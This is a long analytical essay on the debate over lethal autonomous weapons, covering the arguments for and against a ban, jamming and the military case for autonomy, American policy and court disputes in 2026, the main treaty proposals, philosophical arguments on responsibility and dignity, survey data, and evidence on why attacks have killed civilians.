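The temptation to cheat also depends on how much a state would gain, which is only what autonomy adds to the remotely piloted drones and terminal guidance that most proposals would leave legal. If a state that cheated alone got less than 3, no state would be tempted to cheat, even if it were certain to go undetected. The 2015 letter would have let a state that obeyed the ban keep autonomous defences, which should make its worst outcome less bad.

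In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Nasu and Korpela warn that a ban would deprive law-abiding states of a technology that could be decisive. They expect the states investing most heavily in it to stay out of the treaty, which would bind only its members. Those states could build the weapons without cheating, so detecting violations would not solve the problem. But a government that fears this can refuse to join until its rivals do. The danger is mainly to states that join under public pressure at home, or that hold back as a matter of policy while others build.

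Honest states also face this disadvantage without a ban. Anderson and Waxman imagine someone selling a weapon that attacks whoever is shooting and takes no account of civilians nearby. They point out that such weapons are much easier to build than lawful ones, and that the United States and its allies could face them in battle but would not field them. The law of war already restricts the states that obey it, and Anderson and Waxman don't suggest abandoning it for that reason. They propose countering these weapons with better defences, international norms and diplomacy.

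### Whether existing law is enough

Nasu and Korpela say that the law already prohibits an autonomous weapon that behaves unpredictably or performs unreliably. Knowingly using one that nobody can reliably direct at military targets is a war crime, and the law also forbids machines designed to exterminate people of a particular race or nationality. They conclude that a treaty would add nothing if it were "simply concerned about indiscriminate or egregious use". Anderson and Waxman (2017), in *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law*, say that weapons reviews and the rules on targeting cover every weapon, and that very few types, such as chemical weapons, have their own treaty rules. Reviews can also stop a weapon, as when Pentagon lawyers rejected blinding lasers in the 1990s.

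Nasu and Korpela's conclusion is conditional, and their argument succeeds only if the sole objection to autonomous weapons is that they might hit the wrong people. The signatories of the 2015 letter mostly feared cheap weapons that worked. A warlord could buy a drone that reliably kills only soldiers, even though such a drone may be lawful.

The argument also depends on states judging their own weapons honestly, usually out of public view. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) says the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies its directive to specific weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that in March 2019, more than six years after the directive took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to go through its senior review.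 The Pentagon may have built nothing that needed one, but outsiders had no way to tell. Anderson and Waxman, who prefer such internal processes to a treaty, urged Washington to resist its instinct for secrecy.

Groves goes further in *A Manual Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. He argues that these machines decide nothing, and compares them to toasters, which don't decide when bread is brown enough. The British Brimstone missile can search for vehicles that match a stored signature and ignore cars and buses, but in his view the mission planners or the pilot who fired it made the decision to kill. He also imagines a Reaper drone with the same sensors that circles a large battlefield until it finds a column of enemy armour, then fires without further approval. Groves thinks the commander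 who launched it has still made every decision the law requires.

This works for the missile but much less well for the drone. A pilot who fires a Brimstone knows roughly what is in front of it, and little can change before it lands. The commander who launched the Reaper may have done so hours earlier, without knowing where the column would be or who would be standing beside it. That is a problem by Groves's own test, because he thinks a deployment probably breaks the law if the commander cannot cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. He wants an expert manual instead of a ban, like the 1994 San Remo Manual on naval warfare and the 2013 Tallinn Manual on cyber warfare. Such a manual could settle what his test requires, but it would not bind any government.

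Anderson and Waxman's reliance on existing law is also in tension with their small-steps argument. Article 36 requires a review of a *new* weapon, and another software update to an old drone may not count as one. If the steps are too small for a treaty to catch, each may also be too small to trigger a legal review. Anderson and Waxman could answer that the law of war applies to what a weapon does, and so can be applied without settling where autonomy begins. That answer works for distinction and proportionality, which apply to all weapons. It does not work for the Pentagon's senior review, which applies only to weapons on one side of a line that Anderson and Waxman call unstable.

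### Speed, numbers and jammed radios

The first military argument for autonomy is speed, since the faster of two otherwise equal systems usually wins. Warships already carry automatic guns for that reason. Anderson and Waxman expect the same pressure in air combat, where aircraft may eventually turn and fire faster than a remote pilot can follow. Because these aircraft also attack ground targets, automation built for dogfights may spread to those attacks.

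But the speed argument is strongest for weapons that shoot down machines, and few people want to ban those. For attacks on the ground, Anderson and colleagues use an example from Libya in 2011, when NATO's crewed aircraft were reportedly too slow, and could not stay overhead long enough, to hit vehicles moving in towns. The allies asked the United States for surveillance drones and then for armed ones, which were remotely piloted Predators. The example shows the value of staying overhead, but humans still chose the targets.

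The second pressure is the number of drones. If 40 drones each find a target within the same minute and an operator needs 30 seconds to check one, checking them all in that minute would take 20 operators. An army with more drones than operators will want the drones to choose their own targets, but it has other options. Loitering munitions can circle until an operator is free, as long as their batteries last, and one person can approve a specific group of targets without making the drones autonomous.

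Jamming is harder to get around. A piloted drone sends video to its pilot and receives commands by radio. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, so the drone can't pick out the commands, or the pilot loses the video. The link is often worst near the target, where the enemy has put its jammers and a low-flying drone may lose its line of sight to the pilot.

Engineers can first respond with terminal guidance, which needs the link only until the pilot has marked a target. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine used quadcopters against airfields deep inside Russia. Just Security reports that operators picked the final target groups on their screens, and that the drones could correct their course after losing the signal and use onboard cameras to identify and rank targets.

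If the jammers reach further out, the link fails before the pilot has seen anything to mark. The drone can then turn back or crash, and the mission fails, or it can fly on to the area and attack whatever its software recognises as a target, in which case the software makes the choice instead of the pilot. Anderson and Waxman foresaw this in 2013, when they suggested that an army might protect a vulnerable link by cutting it and letting the robot rely on its own programming. With this fallback, a piloted drone becomes an autonomous weapon when the enemy jams its link.

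Jamming makes autonomy necessary only if no alternative is good enough. Both sides in Ukraine also fly drones that trail a long fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, although the cable limits their range and can snag. Terminal guidance covers fixed targets and anything the pilot has seen in time. The remaining targets are mostly moving ones deep inside jammed territory. They matter to any army, but calling autonomy necessary there mainly means that giving up those attacks would be too great a military disadvantage. An army that faces autonomous drones also has a much stronger reason to want its own than one whose enemy has held back, so the argument from jamming partly assumes that a ban has already failed.

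Jamming also undermines the case for relying on existing law, because a commander cannot call off a drone that is out of radio contact. The weapons with the best military justification are therefore the most likely to fail Groves's test, unless they can detect when to stop without a command.

### American policy in 2026

The American government now makes several of these arguments as official policy. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the policy. Commanders must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase American diplomats have described as deliberately flexible. Just Security reads the directive as not currently authorising any offensive, fully autonomous weapon and knows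 of no report that the United States has deployed one, though the Pentagon has not said so directly.

Early in 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. One supplier, Anthropic, refused to remove contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance inside the United States. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) describes the Pentagon's treatment of the company in February and March as unprecedented coercion. The department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the label by two votes to one on 25 September. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer,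 November 2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that the company's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. A California court had found in August that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

A contract that allows "any lawful use" puts into practice the claim that existing law suffices. The dispute also shows that the law permits more than Anthropic would accept, because a contractual restriction on fully autonomous weapons would have been redundant if the law already excluded them. However, the Pentagon also objected to a supplier having any say over military operations, and it might have fought a harmless restriction for that reason.

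The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, orders the armed forces to adopt AI faster and to ensure that no company can disable or degrade a system they depend on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, though waivers of up to a year are possible. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's client note, takes this to cover companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum accuses competitors of using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", the same complaint that underlies the argument that only one side would comply with a ban. But it also promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage". A government that expects to win the race may prefer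 racing to a world where neither side has the weapons, in which case it would have no reason to want a ban even if cheating were impossible.

Trump also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered annual reviews after that. That week *Trump’s AI mandate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, was still urging the department to use the rewrite to build in human control. The January 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the twelfth top-level headquarters running American operations, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that officials were already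 working to a timetable for it.

Congress is also considering rules for these weapons rather than a ban. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies and would also write the human-judgment standard into law. Democrats drafted most of the wording and the Republican majority accepted it. The bill would require that operators can supervise a weapon, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control if something fails. It would also require records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, and a central register of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that the weapons work against enemies who adapt, though the department proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds this year. A drone that attacks alone because the enemy has jammed its radio could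 still keep the records, but nobody could supervise it or take the controls.

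## The case for a ban or binding limits

Campaigners for a treaty want limits that apply to every state that joins it. Limits in American law would not bind Russia or China, and Congress could repeal them. Some campaigners mainly fear how warlords and dictators would use autonomous weapons. Others object to a machine choosing whom to kill, even if civilian deaths fell.

### What each proposal would forbid

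The signatories of the 2015 letter wanted to ban only offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Walsh promised in The Conversation's *We must stop killer robots before they are built* (2015) that armies could still use "any defensive technologies they like". But the signatories never defined meaningful human control, so it is unclear whether they would have banned a drone that hunts only tanks, in a small area, for ten minutes.

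Stop Killer Robots, the campaign that Galliott once supported, has a more detailed programme. According to its *About Us* page, the coalition formed in October 2012 and now has more than 300 member organisations. Its *Our policies* calls for a treaty covering every weapon, whether used for attack or defence, that applies force in response to its sensors instead of an immediate human command. The treaty would ban weapons that do not allow meaningful human control, such as those whose area or time of operation nobody can limit. It would also ban every weapon that uses sensors to target people, even under human control. States could keep the rest if users understood the weapon and its surroundings well enough to predict its effects. Despite the coalition's name, its treaty could therefore allow a drone that picks out and attacks tanks by itself.

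The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war, has called for binding rules since 2021. It gives its current position in ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), which is the fullest statement of the two-tier approach. The ICRC would ban unpredictable weapons, meaning those whose working and effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain. It would also ban weapons designed or used to target people directly. Armies could use other autonomous weapons only under these limits:

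- The targets must be military "by nature", such as tanks, radars, missiles and warships.
- The weapon may operate only for a limited time, in a limited area, and for a limited number of attacks.
- No civilians or civilian objects may be present.
- A human must, as far as feasible, be able to supervise the weapon, intervene and switch it off. Where that is not feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or disable itself.

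The ICRC's argument starts from the fact that someone who launches an autonomous weapon does not choose or know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. In the ICRC's view, the attack still begins at activation, so the user must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful. This is manageable for a weapon that reacts only to enemy submarines, but much harder for one that attacks utility trucks, because soldiers and fleeing civilians may drive the same model, and a truck that carries troops in the morning may be back in civilian use by noon.

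People are harder still, because a lawful target can become a protected person within seconds. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one about to fire it. Some governments read a white flag as surrender and others as a wish to talk. The ICRC adds that a swarm unable to recognise surrender or injury could leave no survivors, which may violate the old rule against denying quarter. It also has a precedent for treating people and objects differently, since most states banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 but the law still allows anti-vehicle mines.

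The three proposals give different answers for the same weapons:

| Weapon | Future of Life Institute letter | Stop Killer Robots | ICRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter that hunts people | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Drone that hunts tanks, no civilians present | Unclear | Allowed under human control | Allowed within limits |
| The same drone over a town | Unclear | Depends on human control | Banned |
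| Border gun that fires at people by itself | Probably allowed, as defensive | Banned | Banned |
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles | Allowed | Allowed under human control | Allowed within limits |
| Remotely piloted drone | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The ICRC concedes more to the military case than its public appeals suggest. Under its rule on supervision, a drone that had lost its radio link could keep hunting tanks on a battlefield with no civilians present, provided it shut itself down afterwards. That would meet much of the argument that drones need autonomy because their radio links can be jammed. The ICRC's rules also don't cover software that only recommends targets, so an officer could still approve a machine's list in bulk.

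Its ban on unpredictable weapons is less clear. In one passage the ICRC worries about machine learning that changes a weapon's behaviour after launch. In another it lists weapons that "incorporate machine learning" among those likely to be unpredictable. Drones generally recognise tanks on camera with a trained neural network, which engineers can freeze before launch. Diplomats would have to decide whether the treaty forbids nearly all such drones, as the second passage suggests, or only those that keep learning in the field.

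The draft issued by the CCW's expert group in July 2026 would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and it calls for human judgement and control. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from August, objected that the draft did not ban targeting people and had dropped the limit to targets that are military by nature. It proposed outlawing weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", which is close to the wording of the mine ban. The ICRC still thought the draft strong enough for states to begin negotiating. On 25 August its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, warned in a joint appeal that the world was "dangerously close" to machines targeting humans autonomously (Al-Monitor, 2026). JURIST's *Autonomous weapons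 prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reported that they wanted to ban both unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people. The November meeting in Geneva produced no firm commitment, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The American ethicist Wendell Wallach would start with a broad ban and then add exceptions. His ten-point plan in *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Communications of the ACM) begins with a principle: "Only moral agents should make life and death decisions about humans." He takes this to mean that designated personnel must authorise each killing in real time, so an order given in advance or a chance to veto is not enough. Weapons that shoot down missiles would be exempt, and perhaps those that attack only uncrewed submarines. A state wanting any other exception would have to ensure that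 humans could control the weapon and that someone would answer for its use.

Wallach saw a problem with requiring so much control. He imagined a four-legged robot carrying explosives to a military outpost, which becomes a makeshift hospital while the robot is on its way. A strict rule would require someone to check the target again before the explosion, but it would also cover cruise missiles, which states will not give up. The two-tier proposals avoid this problem by letting humans set limits before launch, but this means an attack could go ahead without anyone checking the target again.

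### Comparing two worlds

Arkin asks whether a robot would kill fewer civilians than a soldier in the same place. For the signatories of the 2015 open letter, the "key question" was whether to start a global arms race in these weapons or prevent one. They compared a world where the major powers race and mass production makes the weapons "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" with one where the race never starts and armies use AI in ways that do not involve new tools for killing.

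Comparing how many civilians robots and soldiers kill per attack cannot settle whether robots would reduce civilian deaths, because robots could also lead to more attacks. Suppose soldiers carry out 100 attacks that kill an average of four civilians each, or 400 in all. Robots that halved the deaths per attack would kill 200 civilians in the same number of attacks, but 600 if their low price led to 300 attacks. The number of attacks could rise because the weapons spread to more armies and armed groups, or because governments go to war more readily when their own soldiers stay at home.

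Average deaths per attack may not fall either once other people own the weapons. Arkin's ethical governor is software, and a buyer who finds it inconvenient can remove it. Wallach similarly writes that even if the leading military powers are sincere in promising to keep control of their own weapons, they cannot ensure that anybody else will do the same.

This is a good reply to anyone who treats Arkin's comparison as a reason to reject treaty limits. In *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, Arkin himself proposes confining the weapons to narrow missions in wars between states. Those limits protect civilians only where the weapons' owners accept them, so anyone who thinks the limits are necessary has a reason to want them in a treaty.

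The signatories' argument for a ban is weaker than their objection to Arkin, because a ban would not by itself prevent an arms race. They wrote that a race was "virtually inevitable" if *any* major military power pushed ahead. If so, one major power's refusal is enough to undermine the ban, and the American government has already promised to seek a lasting lead in military AI. A treaty without the United States, Russia or China would leave some states racing while others held back.

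In 2015 the signatories could still speak of preventing an arms race from starting. By 2026 Russia had reportedly fielded the V2U, and the Pentagon was planning a command for autonomous warfare. A treaty might still slow the race or keep some weapons out of it, which would be worth having, but the benefit would be smaller than the one the signatories described. They did not estimate how many people would die with or without a ban, and Anderson and Waxman did not estimate how many more might die because of one. Neither side can therefore show with numbers that its approach would be safer.

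### Mass killing by a few people

The signatories thought autonomous weapons were "ideal" for tasks including "selectively killing a particular ethnic group". Remotely piloted weapons are much less suited to this because they need so many people to operate them.

If *N* operators can each make *r* attacks an hour for *T* hours, together they can make at most *N* × *r* × *T* attacks, however many drones they own. Ten operators making six attacks an hour for two hours can make 120, so if they have 10,000 single-use drones, 9,880 go unused. To use them all in that time, they would need more than 830 trained people, any of whom might refuse or warn somebody. Once the drones choose their own victims, the number of attacks depends only on the number of drones, and ten people can launch all 10,000.

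Radio links also limit the scale of an attack. In *Robots and Respect*, the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow explains that long-range drones such as the Reaper send so much data through satellites that an army can fly only a limited number at once in one theatre of war. Few states have the satellites to fly them. Sparrow counts the ability to field more weapons among the military attractions of autonomy, but the limit on drones also restricts how many people an army can kill with them.

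This argument holds even if the robots make no mistakes. A drone that recognised people perfectly would be more useful to someone planning a massacre, who could give it a list of faces or a description of the victims. The precision that Anderson and Waxman hope for therefore adds to the danger. A bomb can also let a few people kill many, but it cannot kill only the members of one group in a street, and the materials for a nuclear bomb are very hard to get.

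The calculation leaves out the other work a massacre requires. Somebody has to buy, arm, transport and launch 10,000 drones, which could take many people and attract attention. A large army that is willing to kill civilians may already have all the operators it needs. Autonomy would make the most difference to small groups, and to governments that do not trust their soldiers to carry out such orders. They are also the least likely to respect a treaty. A ban could help against them only by keeping the weapons out of factories and off the black market, so the argument relies heavily on a ban slowing the weapons' spread.

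A requirement for human approval might not preserve the limit on scale. If one click approves fifty targets, *r* becomes very large and a few operators can again attack thousands of people. Wallach's real-time authorisation would prevent this only if the person had to look at each target. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people and cap on the number of attacks would work better, because they don't depend on how carefully an operator checks targets.

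### Who answers for the deaths

Sparrow made the best-known argument about responsibility in his 2007 article "Killer Robots". It has four premises:

1. Fighting a just war requires that we can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it.
2. A sufficiently autonomous weapon makes choices that neither its programmers nor its commander can control or predict.
3. It is unfair to hold people responsible for what they could neither control nor predict.
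4. We cannot hold the machine responsible, because punishing it would make no sense.

If all four are true, nobody is responsible for the weapon's killings, which other philosophers call a responsibility gap, and it is wrong to use the weapon.

The usual reply to premise 3, and a strong one, is that commanders stay responsible because they decided to launch. Someone who lets a tiger loose in a market cannot predict whom it will attack, but we blame them for the mauling because they knew the tiger was unpredictable. The ICRC takes a similar view of the law, holding that a human always decides to launch and must answer for the attack. On this view, unpredictability is a reason to condemn the commander and to ban the weapon, but it leaves no gap in responsibility.

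Premise 2 is true of fewer weapons than the argument needs. Sparrow now accepts that his argument "ultimately" depends on a more demanding idea of autonomy than the ordinary military one, and that some weapons in development probably have no agency at all. A drone that attacks anything shaped like a particular tank is carrying out its commander's intention, even if it sometimes hits a similar vehicle. Premise 1 is too strict. A well-tested missile can fail and kill someone through nobody's fault, and most people would not call the whole war unjust for that reason. Premise 4 holds, but it supports the conclusion only if the other premises hold too.

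Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) warns that, in practice, victims would struggle to obtain a remedy because it is unclear which individual a court could hold accountable. A commander can blame the tests, the testers can blame the manufacturer, and the manufacturer can blame the conditions in which the army used the weapon. Riesen welcomed this spreading of blame, but it does not help the victims. A treaty could deal with much of the problem by requiring states to keep records and name the officer who must answer for each launch. Sparrow's 2007 argument therefore supports binding rules better than it supports a complete ban.

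### Respect for the people killed

Stop Killer Robots also objects that autonomous weapons "reduce people to data points". It argues that no machine can recognise a human being as someone with rights and dignity, or understand what it means to end a life, so only humans can justify a killing. Sparrow's later argument is a more careful version of this objection. He starts from the American philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that even in war one must treat an enemy as a person and not as an obstacle. On this view, sparing civilians is part of treating people with respect, because a soldier who asks whether someone is a legitimate target acknowledges that the person may have a right not to be attacked.

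Sparrow thinks it is too quick to conclude that a killing is disrespectful because a robot picked the target and nobody asked that question. The robot may be only a tool, in which case the relationship that matters is between the officer who launches it and the people it kills. The officer does not know who they are, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates. Someone who lays a mine cannot know who it will kill, because that has not yet been determined.

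Defenders of autonomous weapons often compare them to mines and long-range weapons, and add that a heat-seeking missile makes no moral choice either. They are right that if being unable to make moral choices makes a weapon wrong, then all these weapons are wrong. Sparrow answers that the comparison may instead make people more uneasy about mines and long-range killing. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, so comparing a weapon to them is an awkward way to show that it is acceptable.

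Sparrow then rebuilds the argument without treating the robot as the killer:

1. The rules of war require us to respect the humanity of our enemies, even while killing them.
2. Shared social understandings partly determine what counts as respect.
3. People widely feel that sending a robot to kill someone expresses deep disrespect.
4. So using such a robot is wrong in itself, and a treaty should prohibit it.

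Sparrow supports the second premise with the example of mutilating an enemy's corpse. This causes no suffering, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt, and what counts as mutilation has varied over time. The example convincingly shows that a method can be wrong because of what it expresses, even if it does no further harm. He admits that relying on convention makes his case "much weaker than critics might prefer".

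The last step of the respect argument is the weakest. People can be mistaken about what is disrespectful, and a feeling that something is horrible may come from films or from fear of malfunctions. Few people would think it worse for a soldier to be killed quickly by a robot than to burn to death slowly in a tank, which the law allows. Sparrow can reply that the law of war has always forbidden some ways of killing while allowing others that hurt more. That makes the respect argument a reasonable ground for states to agree on a ban, but it does not show that a state does something evil by using the weapon before they agree.

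The argument also fits poorly with the distinction campaigners draw between people and objects. A drone that attacks a tank kills the crew inside without any human having considered them individually. If it is disrespectful for a machine to select a soldier in a field, it is hard to see why selecting a tank with the soldier inside is not. The ICRC's legal argument is a better defence of the distinction, because a tank's status rarely changes while a person's can change in seconds. There are exceptions, though. Sparrow points out that a warship with its guns destroyed may give the same radar signal as one still fighting.

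A different reply is that potential victims might care more about surviving than about who or what decides to attack them. Sparrow discusses a claim by Brian Williams, a historian of the American drone campaign, that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to Pakistani army operations because the army was much more destructive. Those drones had human pilots, but defenders of autonomous weapons could argue that civilians would also prefer robots that killed fewer of them. Sparrow answers that people who must choose between two threats have not freely consented to either, so their preference does not justify the attack.

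He is right about consent, but the reply does not depend on it. A person forced to choose between two dangers still knows which is worse, and an army that claims to respect civilians should give that judgment a lot of weight. If autonomous weapons really killed fewer civilians, upholding the dignity objection would mean that some civilians died so that a human made the decision. Many supporters of a ban accept this serious consequence, but they rarely state it so plainly. Enemy soldiers are in a different position, because the law lets armies kill them anyway and fewer civilian deaths would not help them. The dignity argument is therefore more persuasive about soldiers than about civilians, who usually get most of the attention in this debate.

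### What the public thinks

Sparrow's third premise is a claim about public attitudes, so surveys can test it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an online survey that Ipsos conducted in January 2026 with 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were on a seven-point scale. The uses ranged from finding supply routes in satellite images to detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention.

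Support was lower for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones, and fell as the machine did more by itself. The system that killed without human intervention had the least support in every country. People who rejected lethal autonomy on principle were less willing to accept that system, but this belief had little to do with their views of military AI in general. Across the six uses, the best predictor of support was a belief that AI benefits society, followed by hawkish views on military force. Surprisingly, people who saw more risks in AI were also more supportive, perhaps because they thought their country could not do without it.

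These results support Sparrow's premise only in part. People in very different countries are uneasy about machines that kill by themselves, but ranking last of six does not show that these machines provoke revulsion, and Jungherr and colleagues conclude that the public is "conditionally permissive" about military AI. The question also described a defence system that destroys "enemy units", so it does not measure how people feel about an offensive drone that hunts individuals, which they might well dislike more. The survey did not include Ukraine, Russia or Israel.

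Public attitudes may also change if autonomous weapons become as ordinary as submarines and military aircraft. The shared understanding Sparrow relies on would then weaken, so anyone persuaded by his argument has a reason to want a treaty before people get used to the weapons.

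## What the evidence shows about civilian harm

Arkin argues for autonomous weapons on the assumption that they could kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. The same assumption underlies the reply to the dignity argument, that keeping a human in charge might lead to more civilian deaths. Nobody has yet shown in combat that it is true. The nearest evidence is about people, mainly American troops who killed civilians by mistake in Afghanistan and Iraq, and pilots who fly small drones in Ukraine. Machines played a larger part in a few incidents, including a Russian strike in July 2026 that may have been the first by an autonomous drone to kill civilians.

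### Why attacks kill civilians

Larry Lewis of CNA, a non-profit American research organisation that works for the military, has studied civilian harm for well over a decade. He and his colleagues reconstructed incidents from investigation reports, operational records and press accounts, and looked for recurring causes. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) combines their work on Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen. It puts the total at about 2,000 incidents in one passage and several thousand in another.

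From 2006 to 2008, commanders in Afghanistan assumed that civilians died because they were near a legitimate target. They took steps to prevent such deaths, but the number of incidents kept rising. Analysts later found that in about half the cases there was no legitimate target, and troops had aimed at civilians they had mistaken for fighters. A more precise weapon does not prevent this mistake, because the troops have chosen the wrong target.

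CNA (2018) describes a case from Kunar province in May 2011. Soldiers at an observation post that had been attacked every day for a week saw people digging and moving rocks on the next ridge. None wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung over their back. The commander approved an attack in self-defence. They were girls cutting grass for their animals with metal sickles, and they had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass. The attack killed one girl and wounded four, aged 6 to 17.

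Troops can also attach good intelligence to the wrong person, which Lewis and Ilachinski call misassociation. For example, a surveillance crew may lose a fighter's car and start following a civilian's by mistake, and nobody checks again. Or one unit may pass a target's location to another, which looks in the wrong place and mistakes whoever is there for the target.

Sometimes the right information never reaches the person who decides whether to attack. In Afghanistan's Uruzgan province in February 2010, the crew of a Predator drone watched a small convoy for about three and a half hours. Analysts elsewhere were studying the same video and told the crew that children were present. The crew did not pass this on to the American troops on the ground, who called in helicopters. The missiles and rockets killed or injured 23 civilians. The helicopter pilots stopped firing when they saw people running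 from the vehicles in the bright clothing that Afghan women often wear.

In the other half of cases, troops attacked a real target and harmed civilians nearby. They may have expected this and judged it proportionate, but Lewis and Ilachinski say that in most cases they reviewed, nobody foresaw the harm. Families were hiding in a building that the planners thought was empty, or someone drove into the area after the last check. Some weapons missed, and some set off a second explosion that reached further than the first.

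Lewis and Ilachinski count only accidental harm, so "about half" cannot be read as the share of all civilian deaths that come from mistaken identity. The figure applies to armed forces that were mostly trying to avoid killing civilians. When an army kills civilians on purpose, the causes and remedies are different.

### Which mistakes software could prevent

Lewis and Ilachinski suggest starting with four kinds of warning. Software could raise an alert when somebody enters the area around a target, since drone operators often zoom in just before firing and miss people arriving at the edges. It could compare the images planners used to estimate civilian harm with newer ones and flag changes, such as extra cars beside a house. It could detect that the vehicle on the screen is no longer the one the crew had been following. And it could identify a red cross or red crescent, which is hard to see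 through an infrared camera.

In all four, a person still decides whether to attack. Most of the gains they hope for are therefore available without autonomous weapons:

| Cause of harm | What software could do | Must the machine choose the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Troops take civilians for fighters | Question the identification, or wait longer before firing | No |
| Troops attach intelligence to the wrong person | Warn that the person or vehicle has changed | No |
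| Civilians arrive just before impact | Spot them and divert the weapon | No |
| Civilians are out of sight in a building | Look for signs of them in recent images | No |
| The weapon misses | Improve the guidance | No |
| Commanders want to kill civilians | Nothing, if they control the software | No |

Autonomy itself would probably help most where troops shoot because they are afraid. In the first half of 2005, American forces killed or injured more than 500 Iraqi civilians at checkpoints and from convoys, mostly people in cars that seemed threatening. CNA's analysts found that troops tended to fire from much further away than self-defence required. An autonomous machine could have let the cars come closer, as Arkin suggests. A remotely piloted one could have done the same, but an army would need many operators to staff every checkpoint.

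American commanders also reduced civilian harm without autonomous weapons. They changed tactics in Iraq in mid-2005, and casualties at checkpoints fell significantly. In Afghanistan from 2009, planners spent more time learning what normal daily life looked like in an area, and placed snipers in advance so that troops under fire would need fewer air strikes. Civilian harm fell by 20 percent within a year and kept falling. CNA found that the changes did not appear to make the missions less effective or the troops less safe.

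Many of the lessons were about communication, and they count against the expectation that a rule-following machine would do better. Troops used green lasers to warn drivers to stop, but some drivers took green to mean go, and a robot that applied the rules perfectly would have shot them. Commanders in Afghanistan banned warning shots after a few hit civilians, and civilian harm rose because troops had lost one of their few ways to warn drivers.

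CNA makes the same point with early self-driving cars. A 2015 study found that they were five times more likely than ordinary cars to be in a crash, although they were never at fault. They followed the rules but could not anticipate drivers who didn't. Those cars were prototypes, so the figure is weak evidence about self-driving cars today. But the example shows that testing whether a weapon obeys the law of war would not reveal how many civilians it kills.

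### A Ranger's mistake

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes an incident in which US Army Rangers shot fellow Rangers, not civilians. In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon in the mountains of Khowst, in eastern Afghanistan. By his account, they were twenty hours into a firefight, and radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos gave the order, and his men fired on the wrong location. They shot one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

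Mistakes like this are common. Friendly fire caused 19 of 109 American casualties in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, or 17 percent, according to CNA. The case is useful because all of Ramos's sources agreed and all were wrong, so he had no warning. A machine that weighed the same reports would probably also have fired, and with high confidence.

Ramos accepts that AI might have changed the outcome by combining sensor data and flagging contradictions, but he thinks a machine should only inform such decisions, never make them. He expects autonomous weapons to work at high altitude or on the open ocean. In close combat on the ground, he thinks AI cannot replace human judgement, because soldiers infer intentions from context while software only compares pixels with patterns it has learned. For example, a child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb.

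The example is a good one, but his own experience does little to support the claim that machines can never make such judgements, because in it an experienced officer with good equipment and trusted men judged wrongly. Soldiers also misread scenes like the one with the child. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a helicopter crew who saw two people digging in a road and suspected that they were laying a bomb. Nothing required an immediate attack, so the crew moved to look from another angle and saw that the two were children. The children were spared because the crew had time and a better view, and an army could give a machine both. Testing could settle whether the machine would then recognise what was in view.

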